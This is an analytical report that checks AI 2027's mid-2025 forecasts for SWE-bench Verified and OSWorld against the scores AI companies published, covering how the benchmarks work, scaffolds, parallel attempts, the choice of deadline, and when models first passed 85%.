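# AI 2027's mid-2025 benchmark forecasts compared with the scores AI models reached

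## The forecast and the two tests it named

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 until the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at every task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down. According to Alexander's outline in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, and the resulting rapid progress leads to superintelligence by early 2028. In this report, an agent is an AI model that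 carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a mouse and keyboard.

AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy, but it presents its story as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

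The opening chapter, "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents", covers the months just after publication. Companies advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or total a budget spreadsheet, but few people use them. Coding agents do better, taking instructions over workplace chat and making substantial changes to code on their own, which sometimes saves their users days of work. All the agents look impressive in selected examples but are unreliable in practice, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month.

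Two footnotes give numbers for this forecast. The one on computer use is attached to a sentence that calls the new agents more advanced than Operator, a computer-using agent OpenAI had already released. AI 2027 forecast that mid-2025 agents would "score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark of basic computer tasks", compared with 38% for Operator and 70% for "a typical skilled non-expert human" (quoted in wingspan, 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*). Agents would thus close 27 points of the 32-point gap between Operator and such a person within months.

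The coding footnote is attached to the sentence about saved hours and days. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a later review of the scenario, reproduces the footnote. In it, *AI 2027* predicts that coding agents will become more like Devin, a commercial coding agent of the time, and adds, "We forecast that mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified." *AI 2027* gives no scores on that test for existing agents or for people.

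These are the chapter's only two quantitative predictions, as wingspan pointed out, and they draw attention mostly for that reason, since a forecast score can turn out wrong. A public tracker had credited the scenario's predictions with 100% accuracy by mid-2025, but wingspan objected that the claims behind that figure were obvious, very general or already true on the day of publication.

*AI 2027* bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark performance. It considers this part of the forecast much better grounded than the part about 2027, when AI-assisted research begins to push progress above those trends. The two footnotes therefore test the part of the scenario with the most evidence behind it. Two numbers are still a small sample, and wingspan warned that a one-month delay in releasing a single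 model could change the verdict.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from the history of open-source software projects. These projects keep their code in public repositories, usually on the website GitHub, where a user who finds a bug files a report called an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a set of changes to the code that often includes new automatic tests to confirm the repair. For each problem in the benchmark, the agent receives a project's code as it was just before one of these repairs and has to make the repair itself.

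OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows a good example of a bug report, from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user had passed the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to kernS, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, and the program crashed because it tried to read a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The report is a few lines long and contains the commands that caused the crash and the error message.

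The agent receives this report and the whole codebase as it was before the repair. It has to find the function, work out how the program can reach that line with `kern` still empty, and edit the code. With a terminal, it can also reproduce the crash, try a change and run the program again. It submits a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.

A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, neither of which the agent has seen. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the developers' repair and passed after it. For the sympy problem, the added test checks that kernS now turns the text that triggered the bug into the right expression. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the repair and must still pass, so a patch that fixes one bug but causes another can be caught. A problem counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes. The patch does not have to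 resemble the developers' version. An agent's score is the share of problems it resolves, so 85% means 425 out of 500.

The problems come from a larger collection, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which selected 2,294 problems from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Each selected pull request had been accepted by the project, resolved an issue, changed the tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The average codebase had 438,000 lines and the average repair changed 33 of them, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right place. Claude 2, the best model tested, resolved 1.96% of the problems. It had no tools and wrote its patches from files that a search program had picked out.

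Some of the original problems were close to impossible because the report was vague or the tests required details missing from the report. OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem. It removed any problem to which at least one of the three had a serious objection, about 68% of the total. OpenAI drew the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder and released them in August 2024.

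Most of the problems that remained after screening were small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) tabulates the screeners' estimates of how long the problems would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase. They estimated less than 15 minutes for 39% of the problems, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three problems. Nearly half of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django. An agent that scores 85% can fix most small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, which is useful but much narrower than a software engineer's job.

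No one has measured how people score on the full set. The time estimates are for an engineer who finds the solution, and OpenAI expected a typical engineer to resolve fewer than 100% of the problems. In the closest thing to a human trial, the evaluation group METR had engineers fix six of the problems. According to Brand and Denain, four of the six were labeled "under 15 minutes" and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Without a human score for comparison, calling the 85% in the footnote above or below human level would be a guess.

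Published scores do not always cover all 500 problems, because some problems fail to run on a given company's machines. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group, Epoch used 484 problems in its own tests, OpenAI used 477 to evaluate GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 to evaluate Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The omissions seem to matter little. Leaving out the 16 problems that Epoch excludes would change one published score, GPT-5 mini's, from 59.9% to 59.8%.

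### How OSWorld works

OSWorld tests AI agents on a full desktop computer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected the 369 tasks in *OSWorld* from help forums, tutorials, how-to videos and their own daily routines, and set them up on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, an email client, the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP, a media player and a code editor. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the set.

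In one task that Epoch AI uses as an example, a slide presentation is open on the screen and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset after every run. It receives the instruction and a screenshot, and replies with a short piece of code for a mouse or keyboard action, such as clicking a particular pixel, typing text or pressing a key combination. The testing software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot.

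Here the agent might click the second-to-last slide in the side panel, Shift-click the last one, and look through the menus for the duplicate command. After each click, it would check a new screenshot to see whether the click worked. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or uses up the 15 steps that Xie and colleagues allowed.

Then a script inspects the machine. It saves or reopens files where necessary, fetches the relevant part of the final state (a presentation file in one task, the browser's cookies in another) and compares it with the result the task's designers specified. The 369 tasks differ so much that they needed 134 separate checking functions. An agent can earn a fraction of a point for partly achieving a goal, unlike on SWE-bench Verified. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the instruction calls for a feature the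 program lacks, and the agent gets credit on these only for recognising that they can't be done.

OSWorld's scoring script does not check how an agent completes a task. An agent that fills in a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python gets the same score as one that clicks through the cells. Epoch AI judged that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal and that in another 30% code can replace much of the clicking. A rise in OSWorld scores can therefore come partly from better coding.

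The median OSWorld task takes six actions, and about 12% take more than 20. Testers generally leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive accounts, which leaves 361, so the forecast score of 65% means completing about 235 tasks. The OSWorld team overhauled the test in July 2025, and nearly all later scores are for the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified.

OSWorld has a measured human score. Xie and colleagues gave every task to computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or the software. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, close to the 70% in the footnote, with a median time of just under two minutes. On tasks that took people longer than three minutes, their success rate fell to about 50%. The human score is a fairly modest standard for an agent to match, because it reflects how well capable newcomers perform. Someone who edits images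 in GIMP every week would presumably beat a student who has just opened it.

AI models in 2024 scored far below even that. The best result was 12.24%, from GPT-4 working with a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen. No model that saw only screenshots scored above 5.8%. The agents often had a sensible plan but clicked in the wrong place. In a sample of 550 failures by agents built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, more than three quarters included misplaced clicks.

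### Scaffolds and attempts

Both tests evaluate a model together with the software around it, called a scaffold. A language model by itself only produces text, so the scaffold gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and shows it the results. Epoch AI's scaffold for SWE-bench Verified is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the output and chooses its next action, until it submits its work or uses up its allowance of text. Anthropic took a similarly minimal approach for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaving as much control as possible to the model. Other developers add special file viewers, automatic error checks or ways of managing a long history.

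The scaffold can affect a score as much as the model does, so a score is incomplete unless the scaffold is named. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-problem selection from the original benchmark. Brand and Denain report a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified itself. A version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reached 33% in their setup, while its developer published 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some of that gap probably reflects training, since developers tune a model to the scaffolds they expect it to run in.

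Scores also depend on how many tries the agent gets at each task. A single-attempt score is the share of tasks that an agent solves with one try at each. For a parallel-attempt score, the agent makes several tries at each task, and a selection method picks one to submit without seeing the hidden tests. This is a stricter measure than counting a task as solved if any of the tries would have passed, but parallel attempts can still raise the score a lot. In the comments under wingspan's post, readers cited scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified of 72.7% with one attempt and 80.2% with parallel attempts. Developers also use parallel attempts on OSWorld. *Checking in on AI-2027* cites a system called Agent S3, running on GPT-5, that used ten attempts per task.

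Brand and Denain think the single-attempt score matters more because it is closer to what a person gets from a coding tool in daily use, and several attempts cost more. The case for counting parallel attempts is that they show what the technology can do for a buyer willing to pay, and the scenario described the best agents as expensive. Public rankings often mix the two. SWE-bench's main leaderboard for the Verified set includes both simple loops and systems that generate and review many solutions, and its maintainers offer a separate comparison for judging the models themselves.

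Below, "best score" means the highest published result on a test at a given date, and the kind of result is stated. Neither footnote in *AI 2027* specifies a scaffold or a number of attempts, and 85% is much harder to reach with one attempt than with ten.

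## Fixing what was predicted before scoring it

The footnotes don't specify the scaffold, the number of attempts, a starting score for coding or a range of uncertainty, and they give no date more exact than "mid-2025". Each gap can fairly be filled in more than one way, so a scorer who fills them after seeing the results can make the forecast look nearly right or badly wrong.

### The deadline

Most readers would take "mid-2025" to mean around 30 June, 88 days after the scenario came out on 3 April. In a July 2025 comment under wingspan's post, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said he had meant every number in the text to describe the end of its period, and that he counted mid-2025 as ending with August. He conceded that he "never made that clear anywhere" and that the middle of the period was also a natural reading.

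The layout of *AI 2027* supports the later deadline Lifland gave, although an author who names one while the scores are falling short invites some suspicion. The scenario divides 2025 and 2026 into early, mid and late chapters, which makes "mid" the four months from May to August. A panel beside the text shows a date that changes as the reader scrolls, and Lifland pointed out that it starts at August 2025. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that the panel also shows December, the last month of the year's final four-month period, beside the "Late 2025" chapter.

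Wingspan allowed even more time, treating the forecast as open until the fourth quarter began. The extra month would matter a great deal, because a deadline of 30 September would include scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September. However, nothing in the scenario supports that deadline.

The rest of this report uses a deadline of 31 August, 150 days or about 4.9 months after publication. With a deadline of 30 June, agents would have needed to improve 1.7 times as fast to reach the same targets.

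The choice of date matters much more for computer use than for coding, where it hardly changes the score. The top entry on SWE-bench's public leaderboard was at about 75% on 1 July and was still there in October. Wingspan put the best OSWorld score at 45.2% in mid-July, while a commenter quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* found that it had reached 60% by 4 August. A June deadline would therefore turn a narrow miss on OSWorld into a miss of about 20 points.

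### The starting scores

The starting score in the OSWorld footnote is Operator's 38%, so the predicted gain was 27 points. That 38% comes from the original version of the test. On the repaired version, according to *Checking in on AI-2027*, Operator scored 31% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36%, up from 28% on the original. The best score among the older agents was therefore about two points lower on the repaired version.

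There are three candidates for SWE-bench Verified. Wingspan used the top score on the public leaderboard, about 65%, which Augment Agent v0 had reached in March 2025. An outsider would have found this number on the day the scenario appeared. In a comment on wingspan's post, Aaron Staley put the leading entries at 62.4% to 65% and described them as basically what Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved with one attempt.

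Staley also pointed out that the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached a higher score of 70.3% with parallel attempts. He complained that AI 2027 should have stated which score it took as the existing best, since a gain of 15 points in a few months is quite a different forecast from a gain of more than 22.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) eventually gave the starting point as 72%, higher than both figures above, without citing a source. The most likely origin is the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3, a reasoning model that was still unreleased on 3 April. The only evidence for this is that the numbers match, and the authors may instead have reconstructed the 72% when they graded their predictions.

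The table shows how many points a month each starting score requires. The 62.3% in the first row is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-attempt score.

| Test and starting score | Predicted gain | Points a month to 31 August | Points a month to 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt) | 22.7 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 65% (top of the leaderboard) | 20 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
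| SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parallel attempts) | 14.7 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 72% (the authors' figure) | 13 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| OSWorld, 38% (Operator) | 27 | 5.5 | 9.3 |

Whether these rates were bold depends on how fast scores had been rising. Staley listed the single-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October and 62.3% in February 2025, a rise of about 3.6 points a month. The forecast was ambitious if measured from the leaderboard's 65%, because progress had to speed up a little, but rather cautious if measured from the authors' 72%, because progress could slow by more than a quarter.

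AI 2027 does not explain how the 85% and 65% forecasts were made or show the trend lines behind them. For coding, a simple extrapolation comes close to the forecast. If the Claude Sonnet scores had kept rising at 3.6 points a month after February, they would have reached 84% or 85% at the end of August. Staley did much the same calculation in July, with data from one more model, and got 83% or 84%. The forecast may have been made in a similar way, although a starting point of 72% does not fit that line.

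The same extrapolation for computer use falls below the 65% forecast. The best OSWorld score rose from 12% in April 2024, when the test came out, to 38% in January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator. A straight line through those two points reaches about 58% by the end of August. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the forecast assumed some acceleration.

Straight-line extrapolations also become less reliable near the top of a test, where the remaining problems tend to be hard. In July, Staley doubted that any model would reach 85% with one attempt by the end of August, despite his own extrapolation. He had noticed that Anthropic's larger model, Opus, did no better than Sonnet, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex barely beat o3.

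### Which results count

Readers on the LessWrong forum argued at length about whether to count results from parallel attempts, because including them changed the coding forecast from a clear miss to a near miss. *Checking in on AI-2027* included them and concluded that the forecast was off by only weeks. One commenter objected that a benchmark result should not count if the computing costs more than paying a person to do the work, and that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts it had used to get its scores. The company had used up to 256 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The commenter also suspected that the internal model that picks the best attempt might not work well on code outside the projects in the test.

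The post's author replied that benchmarks measure capability, not cost, and that before 2025 no amount of money could have bought such results. This is a good reason to record parallel-attempt scores, but it does not show whether the footnote referred to them.

The evidence mostly suggests that the forecast meant single attempts. The commenter inferred that the authors had not started from the 70.3% because it was not on the public leaderboard when the scenario came out. The authors' later figure of 72% weakens this inference, since it suggests that they were not relying on the leaderboard. The score used to grade the forecast is better evidence. The AI Futures Project used 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, although *Checking in on AI-2027* had reported 80% for the same model, apparently with parallel attempts. If the authors had thought that parallel attempts counted, they would have had good reason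 to use the higher score.

The worst option is to measure progress by comparing a single-attempt score with a parallel-attempt score. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, gained 10.4 points over Claude 3.7 Sonnet with one attempt (from 62.3% to 72.7%) and 9.9 points with parallel attempts (from 70.3% to 80.2%). Comparing the old model's single-attempt score with the new model's parallel-attempt score would give a gain of 17.9 points.

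People also disagreed about whose reported scores to use. AI companies publish results on the day they release a model, from tests they run themselves with scaffolds they choose. The leaderboard lists systems that teams submit, and Staley estimated that it ran about three weeks behind. By October, companies were announcing scores above 80%, while the top score on the leaderboard had not changed since June. One reader asked whether anyone would have predicted four months without improvement there. The post's author answered that better infrastructure around the models is part of progress and ought to count.

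A leaderboard is a public record that no single company controls, but its scores can stay flat just because nobody has submitted the newest models. Company figures are more complete, but they also tend to be more flattering.

The two footnotes are most naturally read as forecasts about agents on the market. The chapter they appear in describes products that customers already use, and the scenario treats internal models separately, with OpenBrain finishing its model Agent-1 in late 2025 and releasing it in early 2026. Scores from unreleased models therefore fit the forecasts less well, though such models may well be the best evidence of what the technology can do. If the authors' 72% does come from o3, their own grading compares an unreleased model at the start with a released one at the end, which makes progress look slower than it was.

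From here on, this report lists single-attempt and parallel-attempt scores separately and never measures a gain from one to the other. For coding, it measures single-attempt gains from 65% and parallel-attempt gains from 70.3%. The 65% may be slightly too high because the leaderboard mixes both kinds of score. The authors' 72% appears only beside their own grading because they have not said which model it describes or how many attempts that model had. Company and leaderboard results both count from the day they were published, and the report names the source. It also mentions published scores for unreleased models but does not use them to decide whether agents hit a target.

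### Most likely is earlier than median

Defenders of the scenario often say that its writers never expected events to move as fast as the story does, which is partly true. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the modal year, the single year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive, from the median, the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, both later than the team's modal year of 2027.

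The story kept its dates partly because shifting the whole plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland recalled that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that the median moved later before publication.

The most likely year can be earlier than the median because delays have no upper limit. A step that should take six months can finish at most six months early, but it can run years late. The probability of a late finish is spread over many years, so none of those years is the most likely, but together they make the median later.

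The effect grows when a forecaster builds a story out of several steps and picks the most likely length for each. Suppose a plan has four consecutive steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking six. The most likely length for every step is three months, so the story lasts 12 months. But the chance that all four steps take three months is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the story is too fast about 87% of the time. The chance of finishing within 15 months is about 48%, and within 18 months about 82%, so the median is 18 months.

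The most likely totals in this example are 15 and 18 months, at about 35% each, rather than 12 months. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* objected to the authors' use of the word "mode" for this reason, saying that a chain of the most likely steps gives neither the median nor the most likely outcome for the whole.

Lifland replied that by mode he meant only the most likely year for the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can take over the work of the best programmers. The team had not built the plot by always choosing the most likely next step, a method he called "a bit degenerate" in the AXRP interview. His example was a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the more likely outcome every month would never include it, although the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. The team considered what felt most likely at each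 point but also tried to keep the whole course of events plausible. Lifland thought in hindsight that they had probably still included too few surprises.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, also found the story unrealistically smooth. It put the most likely version of events at the end of 2027 and the median version around 2030 or 2031. It also predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight, because some unlikely event that the authors had rightly left out would happen anyway.

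This is a reasonable defense of the dates late in the story, but a weak one for the forecasts in the two footnotes. The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, and the benchmark scores fall in the first period, which ran up to mid-2025, before delays could add up. In the example above, a single step runs late 40% of the time, while the full four-step sequence runs late 87% of the time.

A stronger, related argument is that the forecasts were conditional. Lifland described the scenario's path as "our best guess conditional on the AGI timelines depicted". On this view, 65% and 85% are the scores to expect in August 2025 if AGI is coming in 2027, in which case progress would probably be faster from the start. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found some support for this link, since people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher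 benchmark scores than people who expected it later.

Epoch AI also explained why the link between AGI timelines and benchmark forecasts can be loose. Someone who expects AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it may still expect scores to rise quickly. Over five months, scores should also differ little between a world where AGI arrives in 2027 and one where it arrives in 2029. Other forecasters, who did not have to fit their numbers into a story of fast progress, made similar predictions. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025, which the AI Futures Project cites, predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year. That is only three points higher than the forecast in *AI 2027*, with a deadline four months later, so the scenario was slightly more aggressive than the survey.

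It is fair, then, to score the two numbers as ordinary central forecasts, with a small allowance for the fast timeline they belong to. The exact size of that allowance is hard to say because AI 2027 gives no probability or range for either number. A result of 76% would be consistent with a forecast of "85%, and very probably between 75% and 90%", but not with one of "85%, give or take three points".

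## Coding: when models reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified

By 31 August 2025, the best score any AI company had published for one attempt at each of the 500 problems was 74.5%, 10.5 points below the forecast. The first published score above 85% came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to partners. Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, followed on 16 April with 87.6% (Noqta, 2026).

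The table gives the scores companies published for their own leading models. The scores cover the full test unless otherwise noted, and a dash means the company gave no parallel-attempt score.

| Date | Model | Single attempt | Parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 69.1% (477 problems) | – |
| 16 May 2025 | codex-1 (OpenAI) | 72.1% (477 problems) | – |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
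| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | – |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 74.9% (477 problems) | – |
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex (OpenAI) | 74.5% | – |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | – |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | – |
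| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | – |

The single-attempt scores come from similar but not identical tests. For the models it released in May, August and September 2025, Anthropic used the same simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, it ran the whole test five or ten times and published the average. Averaging reduces the effect of luck but, unlike picking the best of several attempts, doesn't raise the expected score.

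The prompts also changed. OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its solutions thoroughly, a short instruction that had not helped the older o3. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the model was told to write its own tests first and to use its tools heavily, "ideally more than 100 times". Some of each small gain may therefore come from better instructions, and a difference of a point or less means little. Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.2% with a larger context window, but Anthropic kept 77.2% as its main result because it had linked the larger window to recent technical faults.

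### The best score at the deadline

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported that the model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and called it the new state of the art. The AI Futures Project still graded its forecast against Opus 4.1 and did not explain why it chose the lower score.

A good reason to choose it is that GPT-5's score leaves out 23 of the 500 problems. GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the other 477, or about 357. Its score on the full test would be 71.5% if it failed all the missing problems and 76.1% if it solved them all. The 23 were also not typical of the test. OpenAI's list includes seven from the plotting library matplotlib and only two from Django, the project that supplies nearly half of the 500.

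In September 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that it had fixed its infrastructure and now reported results on all 500 problems. GPT-5 scored 72.8% in the new comparison, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*. That is 364 problems, so GPT-5 would have solved about seven of the 23 problems missing from the earlier test if nothing else had changed between the two.

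A two-point drop is larger than one would expect from restoring 23 problems, since leaving out the 16 that Epoch AI excludes moved GPT-5 mini's score by only a tenth of a point. Something else may well have changed. Even so, Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by 1.7 points in the only available results on the full benchmark.

The 85% forecast was about 10 points too high whichever score is used. It was 10.5 points above Opus 4.1's score and 10.1 above GPT-5's original score. A comment under wingspan's post put the top of the public leaderboard at about 75.2% on 1 July, which would make the gap 9.8 points.

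A few more weeks would not have made the forecast correct. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for programming, scored 74.5% in mid-September (The Decoder, *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation*), the same as Opus 4.1. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1, it promised "substantially larger improvements" within weeks, but Sonnet 4.5 did not arrive until 29 September, the date of Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (2025). Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, almost eight points below the forecast.

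### Scores from several attempts

Agents came much closer to 85% when they made several attempts at each problem in parallel. *Introducing Claude 4* (Anthropic, 2025) reports 80.2% for Sonnet 4 and 79.4% for Opus 4 with this method. Anthropic discarded patches that broke the tests already visible in the project, then used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. If these results count, the forecast was 4.8 points too high.

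The 80% score that people sometimes also credit to Opus 4.1 probably belongs to the Claude 4 models released in May, since Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.1 gives no score for parallel attempts.

OpenAI had published a higher score, 83.86%, for codex-1, its May 2025 coding model. This was the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts passed the hidden tests. The score didn't depend on picking out the successful attempt, which a programmer using codex-1 would have to do without the hidden tests.

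OpenAI's codex-1 scored 72.1% with one try, according to Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark*. With eight tries, it would have scored 83.86% if OpenAI had been able to pick the right patch every time, and less with a real selection method. It therefore could not have reached 85% in that test.

Sonnet 4.5 raised the parallel-attempt score to 82.0% in September 2025, which appears to be the highest such score any AI company published before April 2026. Counting parallel attempts therefore does not change when models passed 85% in the companies' own results.

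Anthropic might have reported a score of 85% in 2025 if it had kept publishing results from parallel attempts. Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% with one attempt in November 2025, so it needed 4.1 more points, and parallel attempts had added 4.8 for Sonnet 4.5. But the gain had been shrinking, from 8.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.5 for Sonnet 4 and then 4.8, presumably because the model failed a larger share of the remaining problems on every attempt. If parallel attempts count, it is reasonable to suspect that models were near 85% by the end of 2025, but no published result shows it.

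### The slowdown after May 2025

Until May 2025, single-attempt scores rose almost linearly, by about 3.5 points a month. Aaron Staley extrapolated the Claude Sonnet scores to the end of August and got 83% or 84%. When he started from the leaderboard's 75.2% on 1 July instead, he got about 82%.

The real score of 74.5% was 7.5 to 9.5 points below those extrapolations, while AI 2027's forecast of 85% was only one to three points above them. Most of the forecast's 10.5-point error therefore came from progress being slower than the trend.

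The next table breaks the period into stretches between record scores. It uses only Claude models because they led on the full test at each date. The last column shows how much the share of unsolved problems fell.

| Period | Best single-attempt score | Points a month | Fall in unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to 22 May 2025 | 62.3% to 72.7% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 22 May to 5 August 2025 | 72.7% to 74.5% | 0.7 | 7% |
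| 5 August to 24 November 2025 | 74.5% to 80.9% | 1.8 | 25% |
| 24 November 2025 to 7 April 2026 | 80.9% to 93.9% | 3.0 | 68% |

Progress was slowest in the summer of 2025, when scores rose by less than two points in two and a half months. The forecast's deadline fell at the end of that period. Wingspan noted another sign of the slowdown in July, when OpenAI's newly announced ChatGPT agent did about as well on the test as o3, or slightly worse.

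In the autumn, the best score rose half as fast in percentage points as it had before, but a model that already solves three quarters of the problems has fewer left to gain. Between August and November, the share of problems the best model failed to solve fell by a quarter, from 25.5% to 19.1%. This was close to the 28% fall between February and May, although it took a few weeks longer.

Most of the autumn's gain came from Anthropic. Its system card for Opus 4.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, lists a score of 80.9%, compared with 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 76.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A version of GPT-5.1 specialised for coding scored 77.9%, the best OpenAI result in Anthropic's comparison. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. With extended thinking it scored 80.6%, so the extra reasoning did not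 bring it closer to 85%.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, according to Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), and the model's record stood for more than four months. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%. OpenAI calculated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It blamed flawed problems and contamination for much of this slow progress, and stopped reporting its own scores on the test.

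Forecasters who had no stake in the scenario also failed to anticipate the slowdown. According to the AI Futures Project, the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, seven points below what respondents to the survey about AI in 2025 had predicted.

### The first models past 85%

Claude Mythos Preview ended the plateau with a score of 93.9%. It left about 30 of the 500 problems unsolved, compared with about 96 for Opus 4.6. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a LessWrong discussion, called the result a "huge discontinuous jump". The commenter had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

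The same commenter converted scores on the test into 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate rose from 6 hours for Opus 4.6 to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter did not put much trust in these numbers, since a small error about where scores level off would change them enormously. They do show why a 13-point rise near the top of a test can mean more than the same rise in the middle.

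Scores also jumped on other coding tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI that requires larger code changes, Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% and Mythos Preview 77.8%. On a version of SWE-bench covering nine programming languages, Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% and Mythos Preview 87.3%. Mythos Preview kept a wide lead after Anthropic removed problems whose solutions its models might have memorised.

The capability probably existed before the score was published. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a web page summarising the system card, dates the first internal use of an early version of the model to 24 February 2026, one day after OpenAI published its account of the slowdown.

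AI 2027's forecast was about agents that customers were already using. Mythos Preview had the first published score above the coding target, on 7 April 2026, but it fits that description badly. Opus 4.7 fits it well, so 16 April 2026 is the fairest date for reaching the target. The nine-day difference is negligible next to a delay of more than seven months.

The pace of improvement, however, depends on whether Mythos Preview is counted. Without it, the best score rose from 80.9% in November to 87.6% in April, or 1.4 points a month, which is slower than in the autumn of 2025. Generally available models reached 85% at roughly the reduced pace they had kept since the previous summer. Only Mythos Preview, which few people could use, shows a sharp acceleration.

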